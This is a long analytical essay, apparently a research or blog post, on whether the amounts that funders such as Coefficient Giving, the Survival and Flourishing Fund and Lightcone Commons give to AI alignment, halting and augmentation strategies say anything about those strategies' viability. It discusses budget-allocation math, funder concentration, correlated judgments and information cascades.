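Generous funding can be good evidence for one strategy even where thin funding is poor evidence against another. In the second row, someone could reasonably take encouragement from alignment's generous funding without being much discouraged by halting's thin funding. Generous funding is weaker evidence in the third row. Berger describes the early case for AI safety as a low probability of a very big outcome, which suggests that Coefficient has at times been the kind of funder that row describes.

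All these figures are invented. The one that most needs an argument is the probability that a viable strategy gets little money from competent funders. That probability could be high even if the funders make no mistakes, because the best way to divide a budget depends on more than viability.

### How an ideal funder divides a budget

Oehlsen explains that Open Philanthropy's global health team tried to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money towards whatever does the most good with the next dollar until no further move would help. As an example, she compares malaria with childhood cancer. In 2019 malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while tumours killed about 7,420 in high-income countries. Preventive malaria medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child per year. A funder who followed the rule would start with malaria and might eventually fund both, giving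 far more to malaria, but the smaller cancer budget wouldn't mean that cancer treatment doesn't work.

A little algebra shows what the shares depend on. Suppose a funder has a budget B, and that putting xᵢ dollars into strategy i does an amount of good equal to vᵢ log xᵢ. Every doubling of a strategy's money then adds the same amount of good, and vᵢ determines how large that amount is. The funder wants to maximise

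v₁ log x₁ + v₂ log x₂ + … + vₙ log xₙ, where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = B.

The next dollar for strategy i adds vᵢ/xᵢ. If this were higher for one strategy than for another, the funder could do better by moving a dollar, so at the best split it has the same value, λ, for all of them. Each xᵢ is therefore vᵢ/λ. Because the amounts add up to B, λ must equal the sum of the v's divided by B, and so

xᵢ = B × vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

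Each strategy's share of the money is its share of the total v. To see how v relates to viability, suppose a strategy has no chance of success until it has received some minimum m. Its chance then rises with the logarithm of spending, until it reaches the strategy's full viability V at an adequate level of spending A. If success is worth S, then

v = S × V / log(A/m).

So v combines viability, the value of success, and how strongly the chance of success responds to money. If one strategy is ten times as likely to work as another but success is worth a tenth as much, an ideal funder gives them equal amounts, provided both respond equally to money. Alignment and a halt are both meant to prevent the same catastrophe, but a halt would also delay any benefits of advanced AI. Funders who weigh that delay differently will divide their money differently, even if they agree about viability.

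The assumption of logarithmic returns has some support. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges from very low to very high. Suppose about as many problems cost around $10 million to solve as cost around $1 million, and the harder ones are no more valuable. Solving the $10 million group then costs ten times as much in total and does the same amount of good. The argument can apply to a research field or to lobbying for a range of policies, but not where one success matters far more than all the others. Cotton-Barratt also warns that it may fail near the beginning of a field, and spending on halting and augmentation is still small enough for that warning to matter. Taken literally, logarithmic returns would also mean giving every strategy some money, because the value of the first few dollars is unlimited.

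Other assumptions about returns give very different splits. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used a flatter curve for GiveWell's charities. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the spending on something halves the value of the next dollar, while on the curve the post gives for GiveWell, that value falls by only about 23 per cent. With the flatter curve, a funder can put much more into the best option before a second one becomes competitive.

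If the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to x^(−η), the best shares are proportional to v^(1/η). Logarithmic returns correspond to η = 1, and the GiveWell figure, which comes from global health, is η = 0.375. In the 2025 figures, alignment's lead over halting is 35 to 1 at the upper end of the range. That lead would imply a 35-to-1 difference in v if η were 1, but slightly less than 4 to 1 if η were 0.375. Nobody has measured η for AI safety, so one can't tell whether a very lopsided budget reflects a large difference in v or a modest one.

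The share of funding each strategy receives can also change just because a funder's budget has changed. Open Philanthropy reasoned in 2022 that, other things being equal, if its assets changed, its planned giving to GiveWell should change more than proportionally, and its giving in areas with steeper diminishing returns less than proportionally. A funder that becomes much richer may therefore give a larger share to one strategy without having learned anything new about it.

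### Cheap strategies

Two strategies could be equally viable, and equally valuable if they succeed, even though one needs $10 million and the other $1 billion. A funder with $1.01 billion would pay for both in full, and 99 per cent of the money would go to the more expensive one. Someone who read that split as a ranking of viability would wrongly conclude that the cheaper strategy was nearly hopeless.

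With a smaller budget, the order reverses. If both strategies need at least $1 million to get started, the formula gives a v three times as large for the cheap strategy, because log(1,000) is three times log(10). A funder with $12 million would give $9 million to the cheap strategy and $3 million to the expensive one.

Real budgets differ in this way too. According to GiveWell, tens of millions of dollars for asteroid detection had helped reduce expected deaths from impacts to a fairly low number, while the US government's 2010 biodefence budget was $1.09 billion. Asteroid detection received less money largely because finding asteroids is a smaller job.

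Cost probably explains some of the funding gap between alignment and halting, since technical research needs computing power and well-paid specialists, while a letter-writing campaign needs neither. Dickens's median guess for the cost of solving alignment was $100 billion, and ControlAI asks for $50 million a year. Both numbers are very rough, but if they are anywhere near right, splitting the money evenly would make no sense.

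However, low cost can't explain why a request remains unmet. An ideal funder pays for cheap and promising work first, so a campaign that asks for $50 million a year and has perhaps $3–5 million is in a worse position than one that asks for $4 million and gets it. Coefficient could have closed that gap with about 5 per cent of its expected commitments for 2026. Its failure to do so is better evidence than the campaign's budget that it has a low opinion of the campaign, though it could doubt the organisation or its cost estimate rather than the idea of a halt.

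### Strategies that need a minimum effort

Some strategies achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size. For example, a bill fails whether it wins 10 or 49 per cent of the votes in a legislature. Spending on such a strategy has increasing returns at first, and diminishing returns only after the strategy passes that size.

*Concave and convex altruism*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, explains why the usual rule of giving to whatever does the most good with the next dollar fails here. A donor who always follows it may never start on a strategy that would have done more good in the end. Donors also need to coordinate. Suppose a campaign needs $50 million to have any effect, and ten donors have $5 million each. They may all think it the best use of their combined money, but each should give to something else unless the other nine will also contribute. If they don't coordinate,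 the campaign gets nothing, and an observer would be wrong to treat its lack of funding as ten independent rejections.

A threshold can also turn a small disagreement about viability into a large difference in spending. Suppose the best alternative use of the same $50 million has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. A funder who thinks the campaign has a 4 per cent chance should give it nothing, while one who thinks it has a 6 per cent chance should pay the full $50 million.

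Miotti and colleagues put the funding threshold for ControlAI's plan between $30 million and $80 million a year. If they are right, the halt strategy still has too little funding for anyone to observe whether it works. The difficulty of coordinating funders is a weaker excuse for this shortfall when one funder is very large. Coefficient promised Resolution $160 million and could meet a threshold of this size alone.

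A large funder may have good reasons not to pay the whole cost of political work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that a policy group's funding sources affect its influence. Groups on the political right benefit from donors recognised as right-of-centre, and European groups benefit from European donors. Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want less than half of their funding to come from any single source. If such a group can raise only $2 million elsewhere, it can take less than $2 million from its largest funder, however promising that funder thinks its strategy is. A laboratory that studies neural networks has less reason to set such a limit.

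### The comparison with a stock market

Some people defend the inference by comparing philanthropy with a stock market. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, if investors are rational and have the same information, prices already reflect it, and nobody can consistently do better than the market. *Market efficiency of philanthropy*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to donors. If all of them want to help others as much as possible and rely on public information, an outsider shouldn't expect to find a better opportunity than they have.

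Even if philanthropy were efficient in this sense, a strategy's budget would be a poor guide to where to give. A company with a high market value isn't necessarily a better investment than a small one, because its share price already reflects its prospects. Similarly, ideal donors would keep moving money until the next dollar did equal good in every strategy. A new donor would then gain nothing by choosing the best-funded one.

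Philanthropy also lacks several features that make stock prices informative. It has no price that donors can compare with what a strategy seems to be worth, as traders do with shares. Donors see only how much money a strategy has received, which depends on its cost as well as its promise. Charity as a whole also has no common unit of success. *How efficient is the charitable market*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites abortion and gun control as subjects on which some people consider harmful what others consider good. It adds that some charities told GiveWell's founders that no donor had ever asked them for evidence of results. These last two problems are smaller in AI safety, because its main funders share the aim of preventing a catastrophe and employ people to ask for such evidence.

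Pessimists also have no way to bet against a strategy. An investor who thinks a company is overvalued can short its shares, which pushes the price down. A donor who thinks alignment research is hopeless can only decline to fund it. If three of ten funders each give a strategy $10 million and the other seven think it worthless, the total is $30 million. The total would be the same if the seven had never heard of the strategy, or if they liked it but preferred something else. Funding totals therefore reflect the views of optimists much better than those of pessimists.

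A trader who is often wrong loses money and, with it, influence over prices. A foundation's wealth depends instead on its donor's investments, and a failed grant costs it no more than a successful one of the same size. Grantmakers can lose their reputations and their outside donors, but that takes a long time when nobody can tell which grants have failed, and in AI safety the clearest proof that a strategy had failed might be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

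The largest funder also reports a gap in cost-effectiveness that wouldn't exist in an efficient market. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving told potential donors that it could usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main source of money. Good Ventures had chosen not to pursue some of these opportunities, and others needed money from a different donor. Coefficient made the estimate itself while trying to attract donors, so the true gap may be smaller.

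Coefficient also admitted in the same appeal that it was "playing catch-up" because it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI had made technical safety research more valuable. By its own later standard, the source of most alignment funding had been giving technical safety too little.

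## How many independent judgments lie behind the money

When Coefficient was slow to fund technical research, the whole field was slow to fund it, because no other funder was large enough to make up the difference. Thirteen funders of equal size would each have made their own mistakes, and some of those mistakes would have cancelled out. When one funder supplies most of the money, its mistakes carry over into the totals almost in full. How strongly the totals indicate which strategies are viable therefore depends on how many separate judgments they reflect.

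### Counting funders by weight

A plain count gives the smallest funder as much weight as the largest. The effective number of funders corrects for this. Divide each funder's giving by the total to get its share s, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the result:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four funders each give a quarter of the money, the squares of their shares add up to 1/4 and the effective number of funders is 4. If one of the four gives 97 per cent and the others give 1 per cent each, the effective number is 1.06. The sum of the squares is also the probability that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder.

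According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient gave 72 per cent of the money in 2025, and Longview, the next largest funder, gave 11 per cent. The squares of the funders' shares add up to 0.54, so the effective number of funders was about 1.8. In 2026, Coefficient's share is expected to fall to 54 per cent and the effective number to rise to 3.0.

Much of that rise depends on targets and estimates. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis each gave half of what Manifund expects, the effective number would be only 2.2.

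Some donors also give through more than one funder. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, Moskovitz is to pay about $29 million and Tallinn about $34 million. When Lightcone Commons launched, it expected about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn. Grouping this money by donor, and adding Moskovitz's share to Coefficient's, lowers the effective number for 2026 from 3.0 to 2.9. Adding BlueDot to Coefficient and counting Macroscopic and Astralis as one funder lowers it to 2.8. But treating Macroscopic and Astralis as one overstates their overlap, because the joint call for proposals they announced in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is worth only around $10 million.

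Grouping by donor may also be wrong. Moskovitz pays for part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, but the fund's recommenders do most of the judging. Overlap matters much less than Coefficient's size.

These numbers greatly weaken the case for deferring to funders. In the earlier example, where each funder had a 60 per cent chance of being right, a unanimous vote of 13 funders multiplied the odds on a strategy by about 195. A unanimous vote of three multiplies them by 3.4, and a unanimous vote of two by 2.25.

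The effective number measures how much each funder shaped the totals, which has little to do with how good its judgment is. A fund that gives $4 million may have thought as carefully as one that gives $1 billion. Knowing how each of the 13 funders divided its own money among alignment, halting and augmentation would therefore be more informative than knowing the totals.

### Judges who err together

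Even equal funders may provide few independent judgments if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges each estimate a strategy's viability, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

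With 13 judges and a correlation of 0.5, m is 13/7, or about 1.9. Adding more judges would hardly increase m, since it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

With unequal shares, the formula becomes m = 1/(H + ρ(1 − H)), where H is the sum of the squared shares. The table applies it to the real funders.

| Correlation between errors | 13 equal funders | Funders of 2025 | Funders of 2026, expected |
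|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Nobody has measured this correlation among AI safety funders, but it is unlikely to be close to zero, since they share people and projects. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Michael Belinsky led that programme until he moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The two biggest individual donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, may also share a bias, because Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both have large financial stakes in AI.

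The same reasoning applies within an organisation. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, and counting them as one judge would be unfair. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance and policy, has written that the staff often disagree about which grants to recommend and have never decided by majority vote. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 43 would be worth about three independent judges. The correlation may well be higher, because they work under the same leadership and recommend grants mostly to the same donor.

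### What the main donor prefers not to fund

Coefficient's staff recommend grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. The distinction hardly mattered until 2023 and 2024, when Good Ventures, which had accepted nearly every recommendation, withdrew from several areas.

In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, published a list of people and work that he believed could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy. It included MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, several programmes for talented students, Lightcone itself and, with much less confidence, Redwood Research. It also included "any kind of intelligence enhancement work" (the augmentation strategy). Habryka added many of the people who had shaped the field, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, meaning that they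 could not get funding for the work they considered most important.

Habryka thought the reason was reputation. In his view, the foundation avoided people who might say something controversial, and it refused to fund policy work even slightly right of centre because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He also said several staff members had confirmed to him that an organisation doing more than a little work in an excluded area could lose its funding for everything else.

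Habryka's own organisation was on the list, and he warned readers that he was partly speculating about motives. In the discussion that followed, he conceded some exceptions, including FAR.AI. One commenter pointed out that many early safety researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, did not need the foundation's money because they worked for companies or governments. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, has since received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant.

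Later events contradict other parts of the list. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient, and MIRI has had $10 million from Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also helping to pay for the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka's organisation runs. Habryka may have been right in 2024, since the donor and the foundation may have changed their minds, but within two years the list was no longer a reliable guide to what Moskovitz would not fund.

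The entry for intelligence enhancement has held up better. None of the grants Coefficient has highlighted went to this area. In 2026, someone who works in it commented on Coefficient's recruiting post that they had asked staff whether it was worth applying to be a grantmaker for the area and had received no answer. The lack of an answer fits Habryka's claim, but it is weak evidence of a policy.

Muehlhauser replied to such criticism in late 2024, writing that most of the guesses he had heard about why the foundation had turned somebody down were wrong. Often the staff thought the work was good but had other priorities that quarter or considered another funder better suited to it. The staff also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures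 had just stopped funding. He described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible AI funders they advised.

Muehlhauser confirmed part of the complaint about conservative policy work. Good Ventures had told his team that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy but did not come close to excluding everything "even slightly" right of centre. His team had searched for such projects for years, with millions of dollars available from other donors, but had found few that looked good enough.

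The two men also disagreed about how much those other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, in particular for his own team, and gave the counterexample of a large fund that had received most of its money from other donors. Habryka accepted the example but argued that Open Philanthropy deserved only about half the credit for it. Muehlhauser acknowledged that these donors turned down most of his team's recommendations. A project that Good Ventures ruled out could therefore still get money from other donors, but was unlikely to.

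If a donor refuses to fund a type of work whatever its merits, thin funding is equally probable whether the strategy would succeed or fail. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the lack of money is no evidence about viability. If Habryka is right about intelligence enhancement, this applies to the largest share of the money that might otherwise have gone to it.

The halt strategy is harder to judge. Muehlhauser wrote that the foundation was very uncertain how large the risk was and what would reduce it, so it had mostly funded training and the production of basic knowledge rather than advocacy for particular measures. Such a rule would keep money from both a campaign for a ban and a campaign for a specific licensing law. It rests on the strategic judgment that it was too early to commit to one policy, which leaves open whether a well-funded campaign could win a halt.

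Another commenter in the discussion of Habryka's list alleged more directly that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several people who wanted to explain the risks plainly to policymakers. According to this commenter, the foundation's staff would say that these people were too inexperienced and might do harm. The commenter named no cases and conceded that the foundation may have been right in some. If staff fear that clumsy advocacy could backfire, they may turn down campaigns for a halt even when they consider a halt achievable.

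### Too few people to assess the grants

Work that a donor is willing to fund still needs someone to assess it. To commit $1 billion in 2026, Coefficient's 43 AI grantmaking staff would need to account for about $23 million each. In Coefficient's 2026 recruiting post, staff wrote that they routinely finished hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, and that they had extended the latest deadline because too few people had applied.

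The team also increasingly decides for itself which projects the field lacks, recruits a founder for each one and helps them get started, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. It closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this work. A strategy can therefore miss out on funding because nobody at Coefficient has had time to think about what it needs. The post's examples of missing projects did, however, include technology for verifying agreements, which a treaty to halt AI development would depend on.

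Scott Alexander, a blogger who has assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the shortage hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which trains journalists to cover AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time assessors who spend a month or two giving away millions of dollars. He argued that if this was easy, Coefficient could do it too, and if it was hard, the fund was probably doing harm and should stop.

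Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient rates highly may still be short of money:

- It may want a wider range of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is scarcer.
- It may have good uses for more money, but none as good as Coefficient's other options.
- It may only recently have become able to spend more, when Coefficient has already made it a grant and cannot afford to reassess every grantee every few months.
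- It may be waiting for Coefficient's staff to get round to it.

He also suspected that in some cases a large new grant was already coming but was not yet widely known. He had information about a few of the fund's other grantees that made him more pessimistic about them than the fund's assessors were, and he wondered whether the assessors would have made the same decisions with more time.

Only the second of the four reasons is a judgment about the value of the work, and it concerns what additional money would achieve, not whether the approach can succeed. The last two describe delays of months, so they can explain why METR is waiting for a renewal but not why halt campaigns have had so little money for years. The second reason and a lack of staff time to develop the area are more plausible explanations for the campaigns' lack of money. Of these, only the second reason would count against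 the campaigns, and only somewhat.

### Different panels, same applications

Ideally, one would test how much a distribution of money depends on the judges by giving the same applications to several panels and comparing the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something close to this. In 2025 it had twelve recommenders, six on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness tracks. Recommenders on every track could assess any application that had already won a small preliminary grant, whatever its subject.

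Each recommender estimates how much good each additional amount of money given to an applicant would do, and revises these estimates after discussion with the others. The donor makes similar estimates for the recommenders to express how much money to entrust to each. Software combines the estimates into proposed grants, which the donor can adjust. A simulated recommender, based on the average of everyone's estimates, also gets a share of the money to allocate.

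According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Main Track recommended $15.0 million in 2025, somewhat above its expected range. The Freedom Track recommended $14.0 million, though the organisers had expected $2–4 million. Only $1.1 million of the total went to applicants who had asked to be considered only for the Freedom Track, so the Freedom recommenders were acting as a second general panel.

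The gap grew in 2026. The Freedom Track was again expected to recommend $2–4 million but recommended $31.22 million, while the Main Track recommended $13.49 million and the Fairness Track $8.02 million. These totals show how easily money can move from one set of judges to another within a single round. They don't establish that the Freedom recommenders were unusually keen on everything, because a track's total depends on how much the donors trust its members as well as on how much its members want to spend.

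The grants to individual organisations say more about disagreement. The table gives six from 2025.

| Organisation and its work | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, halting AI development | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Ovelle Bio, fertility biotechnology | $559,000 | $0 | $0 | $108,000 |
| PIBBSS, alignment research and fellowships | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
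| SecureDNA, screening of DNA orders | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| GovAI, research on AI governance | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| Palisade Research, demonstrations of AI risk | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |

MIRI got 97 per cent of its money from the Freedom Track. Most of the gap between the tracks could reflect a conflict of interest rather than a disagreement about halting, because MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both on the Main Track. The Freedom Track had only three members, so MIRI's grant largely depended on their opinions and on how much Tallinn trusted them.

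Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI appears among the 88 published recommendations, and MIRI's grant was just under 5 per cent of the round. Tallinn himself wants limits on AI, so this is some evidence against the idea that groups seeking a halt get little money only because Coefficient dominates the field. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear that ControlAI and PauseAI had applied.

The only augmentation grant, to Ovelle Bio, came from the Main Track and the simulated average. If the Freedom and Fairness panels had been the only judges that year, augmentation would have received nothing.

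Across all 88 recommendations, the Main and Freedom tracks both funded 46 organisations. Main funded 14 that Freedom did not, Freedom funded 25 that Main did not, and three received money only from Fairness. The correlation between the amounts that Main and Freedom gave is 0.03, or 0.07 without MIRI, so the amount an organisation received from one track was almost no help in predicting what it received from the other.

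Those correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement. The list leaves out applicants whom every panel rejected, and including them would raise the correlations. A panel may also give less to an organisation because another panel has already covered its needs, which may be why the simulated average gave MIRI nothing. Even so, competent people who read and discussed the same applications made quite different decisions. Different grantmakers at Coefficient might likewise have distributed the money noticeably differently.

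The fund also has reputational limits. Its organisers announced in September 2026 that they did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. They consulted nine outside organisations on 30–35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was disputed. Ethan Ashkie, the organisers' chief executive, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go forward. A protest movement is more likely than a research lab to break a rule against inflaming debate, so halt groups may face a similar obstacle at two funders that otherwise judge quite differently.

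### A panel with advocates on it

Lightcone Commons is meant to involve more people in judging which projects should get donors' money. Donors can read the applications and almost all of the evaluations before they commit anything. They then choose grants themselves or entrust part of their budget to one or more evaluators. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money donors assign to them. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

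Dividing the cost by a fixed rule removes a common reason for donors to wait. A donor who expects others to fund a good project would rather save their own money for projects that nobody else will support. If several donors do this, a project they all like may get nothing.

Evaluators can recommend any organisation, including one that has not applied. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka promises "no vetoes or constraints" on what they recommend. The fifteen evaluators that Manifund listed in November 2026 include Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reprogenetics. If a round with these evaluators gave little to halting or augmentation, a lack of sympathetic evaluators would not explain it, although donors might have assigned those evaluators little money. A generous grant would be weaker evidence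 of viability, because Soares would presumably favour halting regardless of the quality of that round's applicants.

The fifteen are also not fully independent. Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, both among the fifteen, served as recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Mowshowitz says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in the fund's process four times. Lightcone Infrastructure also recruits many evaluators from its own network, so a blind spot common among LessWrong users would probably affect both processes.

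### The case for more large funders, and the risk

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argues that two funders of Coefficient's size would be better than one twice as big. He acknowledges that he has an interest in this view, since he sells advice to people who might set up a second funder.

Lewars measures concentration by whether anyone else could take over as an organisation's main supporter if its largest funder left. He thinks nobody could do so for many of Coefficient's grantees. He has sat in strategy meetings where an organisation's staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If that is common, a dominant funder influences plans before it receives any applications. People who would have liked to work on halting or augmentation may propose something else, and the funder's staff could then honestly say that they had looked for good projects in those areas and found few.

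He also points out that relying on one funder creates a single point of failure. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable foundation collapsed too. This seriously harmed grantees, even though the foundation had supplied only a small part of the field's money.

However, Lewars acknowledges that new foundations would compete with Coefficient for the same few experienced grantmakers and that their early grants would probably be worse. If they hired people with the same background, they would increase the number of funders without adding much independence. They might also pay twice for the same project by mistake.

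A larger worry is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom described with the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When several parties can each act alone, a harmful project goes ahead if just one of them wrongly thinks it beneficial. If each of n independent funders has a 10 per cent chance of making that mistake about a project, the chance that the project gets money is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27 per cent for three funders and 75 per cent for 13.

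People in the field are aware of this danger. FTX's foundation had given many individuals budgets to make grants on their own authority. In November 2026, Nathan Young, a Lightcone Commons evaluator, thought the field might be returning to those habits. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked which grants had done the most harm and how Lightcone Commons could avoid repeating them.

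Lewars replies that the curse is a reason to have a handful of professional funders who consult each other, perhaps fewer than fifteen, rather than a hundred who don't. He adds that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a bad decision. This seems right as far as harmful projects go, since funders who consult each other before deciding will make fewer reckless grants. But they will also agree more often, so each decision adds less evidence about which strategies are viable.

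If one optimist is enough to get a project funded, as in the curse, then a strategy that gets nothing from many independent funders has failed to persuade even the most optimistic of them. In the earlier example of funders who miss many good strategies, one refusal lowered the estimate of viability only from 30 to 25 per cent. Three independent refusals lower it to 17 per cent, and 13 lower it to less than 2 per cent.

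Halting and augmentation have each received some funding, so these figures overstate the case against them. But they show how much depends on the number of independent judgments. If Anthropic's founders each set up a separate foundation, as Lewars hopes, and those foundations also judged both strategies on their merits and declined to fund either, outsiders would have much more reason to be pessimistic than they do today.

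## Herding among funders and researchers

Funders with separate money and staff may still not judge independently. One may learn that others have turned a project down, assume they had good reasons, and turn it down too. Economists call this herding, which means following other people's choices instead of one's own information. People may herd because they think the others know more, or because they fear being wrong alone.

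### How a cascade forms

Sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another, even when they have enough information between them to avoid it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), using a model in which people decide one after another. Each person sees what the earlier people chose, but not what those people privately knew.

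Suppose funders decide in turn whether to back a strategy that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each funder studies it alone and reaches a private verdict that is right 70 per cent of the time. Ada goes first and has only her own verdict, so she follows it. Ben goes second and can work out Ada's verdict from her choice. If his verdict agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two verdicts cancel out and he tosses a coin.

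Cleo decides third. If Ada and Ben have both backed the strategy, she knows that Ada's verdict was favourable and that Ben's probably was. Based on their choices alone, the probability that the strategy is good is 75 per cent. An unfavourable verdict of her own would lower that to 57 per cent, still above half, so she backs the strategy whatever her verdict. Dan therefore learns nothing from Cleo's choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he also backs the strategy, and so does everyone after him.

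This is an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which later choosers ignore what they privately know. Two refusals at the start would also have produced a run of refusals. If Ada and Ben had chosen differently from each other, their choices would have cancelled out, leaving Cleo in Ada's position.

If p is the chance that a private verdict is right, the possibilities after two funders are:

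- a correct cascade has started, with probability p(1 + p)/2, or 59.5 per cent
- a wrong cascade has started, with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 19.5 per cent
- no cascade has started, with probability p(1 − p), or 21 per cent.

In the last case the process starts again with the next two funders. The eventual cascade therefore has a 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent, chance of being wrong, compared with 30 per cent for a single funder judging alone. If eleven funders had instead voted on their private verdicts, the majority would have been wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

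The difference is even larger for an outsider who sees only the grants. Eleven independent favourable verdicts would multiply the odds that a strategy is viable by (7/3)¹¹, or about 11,000. Eleven identical choices in a cascade would multiply them by about 3, because only the first two choices carry information.

The outcome also depends on the order of the private verdicts. If the first two are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everyone backs the strategy, but if the order is reversed, everyone refuses it.

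A respected leader can make the outcome worse. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if the first person is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else should follow immediately. If Ada is right 71 per cent of the time, Ben copies her instead of tossing a coin, and the whole group is right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75. Coefficient could have this effect on smaller funders if they wait for its decision and think it is slightly better informed than they are. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided the problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

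Refusals are especially likely to lead to more refusals. In the 1992 paper's example, a manuscript is sent to one journal after another, and a referee who hears that two journals have rejected it will lean towards rejecting it too. Because an acceptance ends the process, only rejections can cascade. Similarly, a charity stops asking once it has all the money it needs, so refusals accumulate for those that keep asking. The 2021 survey mentions patients who refused good kidneys because others ahead of them in the queue had done so.

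### What breaks a cascade

A cascade is fragile because it rests on so little evidence. If an unfavourable report as reliable as one private verdict is published after Ada and Ben have backed the strategy, the probability that the strategy is good drops to 57 per cent, and the next funder's choice again depends on their own verdict. A funder with much better information can also break the cascade. So can an overconfident funder who follows her own verdict, which helps the others by revealing what she thinks.

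The mere suspicion that circumstances have changed can be enough to break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a case in which, after 100 people have chosen, there is a 10 per cent chance that the right answer is redrawn at random, and so a 5 per cent chance that it changes. The crowd switches more than 9 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes. Circumstances in AI change every few months, so a cascade alone is a poor explanation for why a strategy has been neglected for many years.

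Funders can also avoid cascades by sharing their reasons as well as their decisions, since later funders can then combine all the evidence. AI safety funders do talk to one another. They also choose how much to give, which reveals more about their opinions than a yes or a no. The simple model therefore overstates the risk of cascades in grants. It fits refusals better, because every refusal amounts to zero dollars, whether the funder almost said yes or thought the idea absurd.

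### Being wrong in company

Some people who follow the crowd privately think it is mistaken. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled managers who protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring substantial private information. This can be rational for the manager, but it wastes information that would be useful to everyone.

In the model, employers have to guess which managers are able. Lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*, summarise the reasoning. Able managers all observe part of the same truth, while the others observe unrelated noise, so two able managers tend to agree. A manager who makes the same choice as a colleague therefore looks more able. If the investment fails, they share the blame, because even able managers can be misled by something unpredictable. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in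 a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that, except in degenerate cases, this kind of herding can occur even if able managers' information is not correlated, so concern for reputation can cause herding more widely than the original model suggested.

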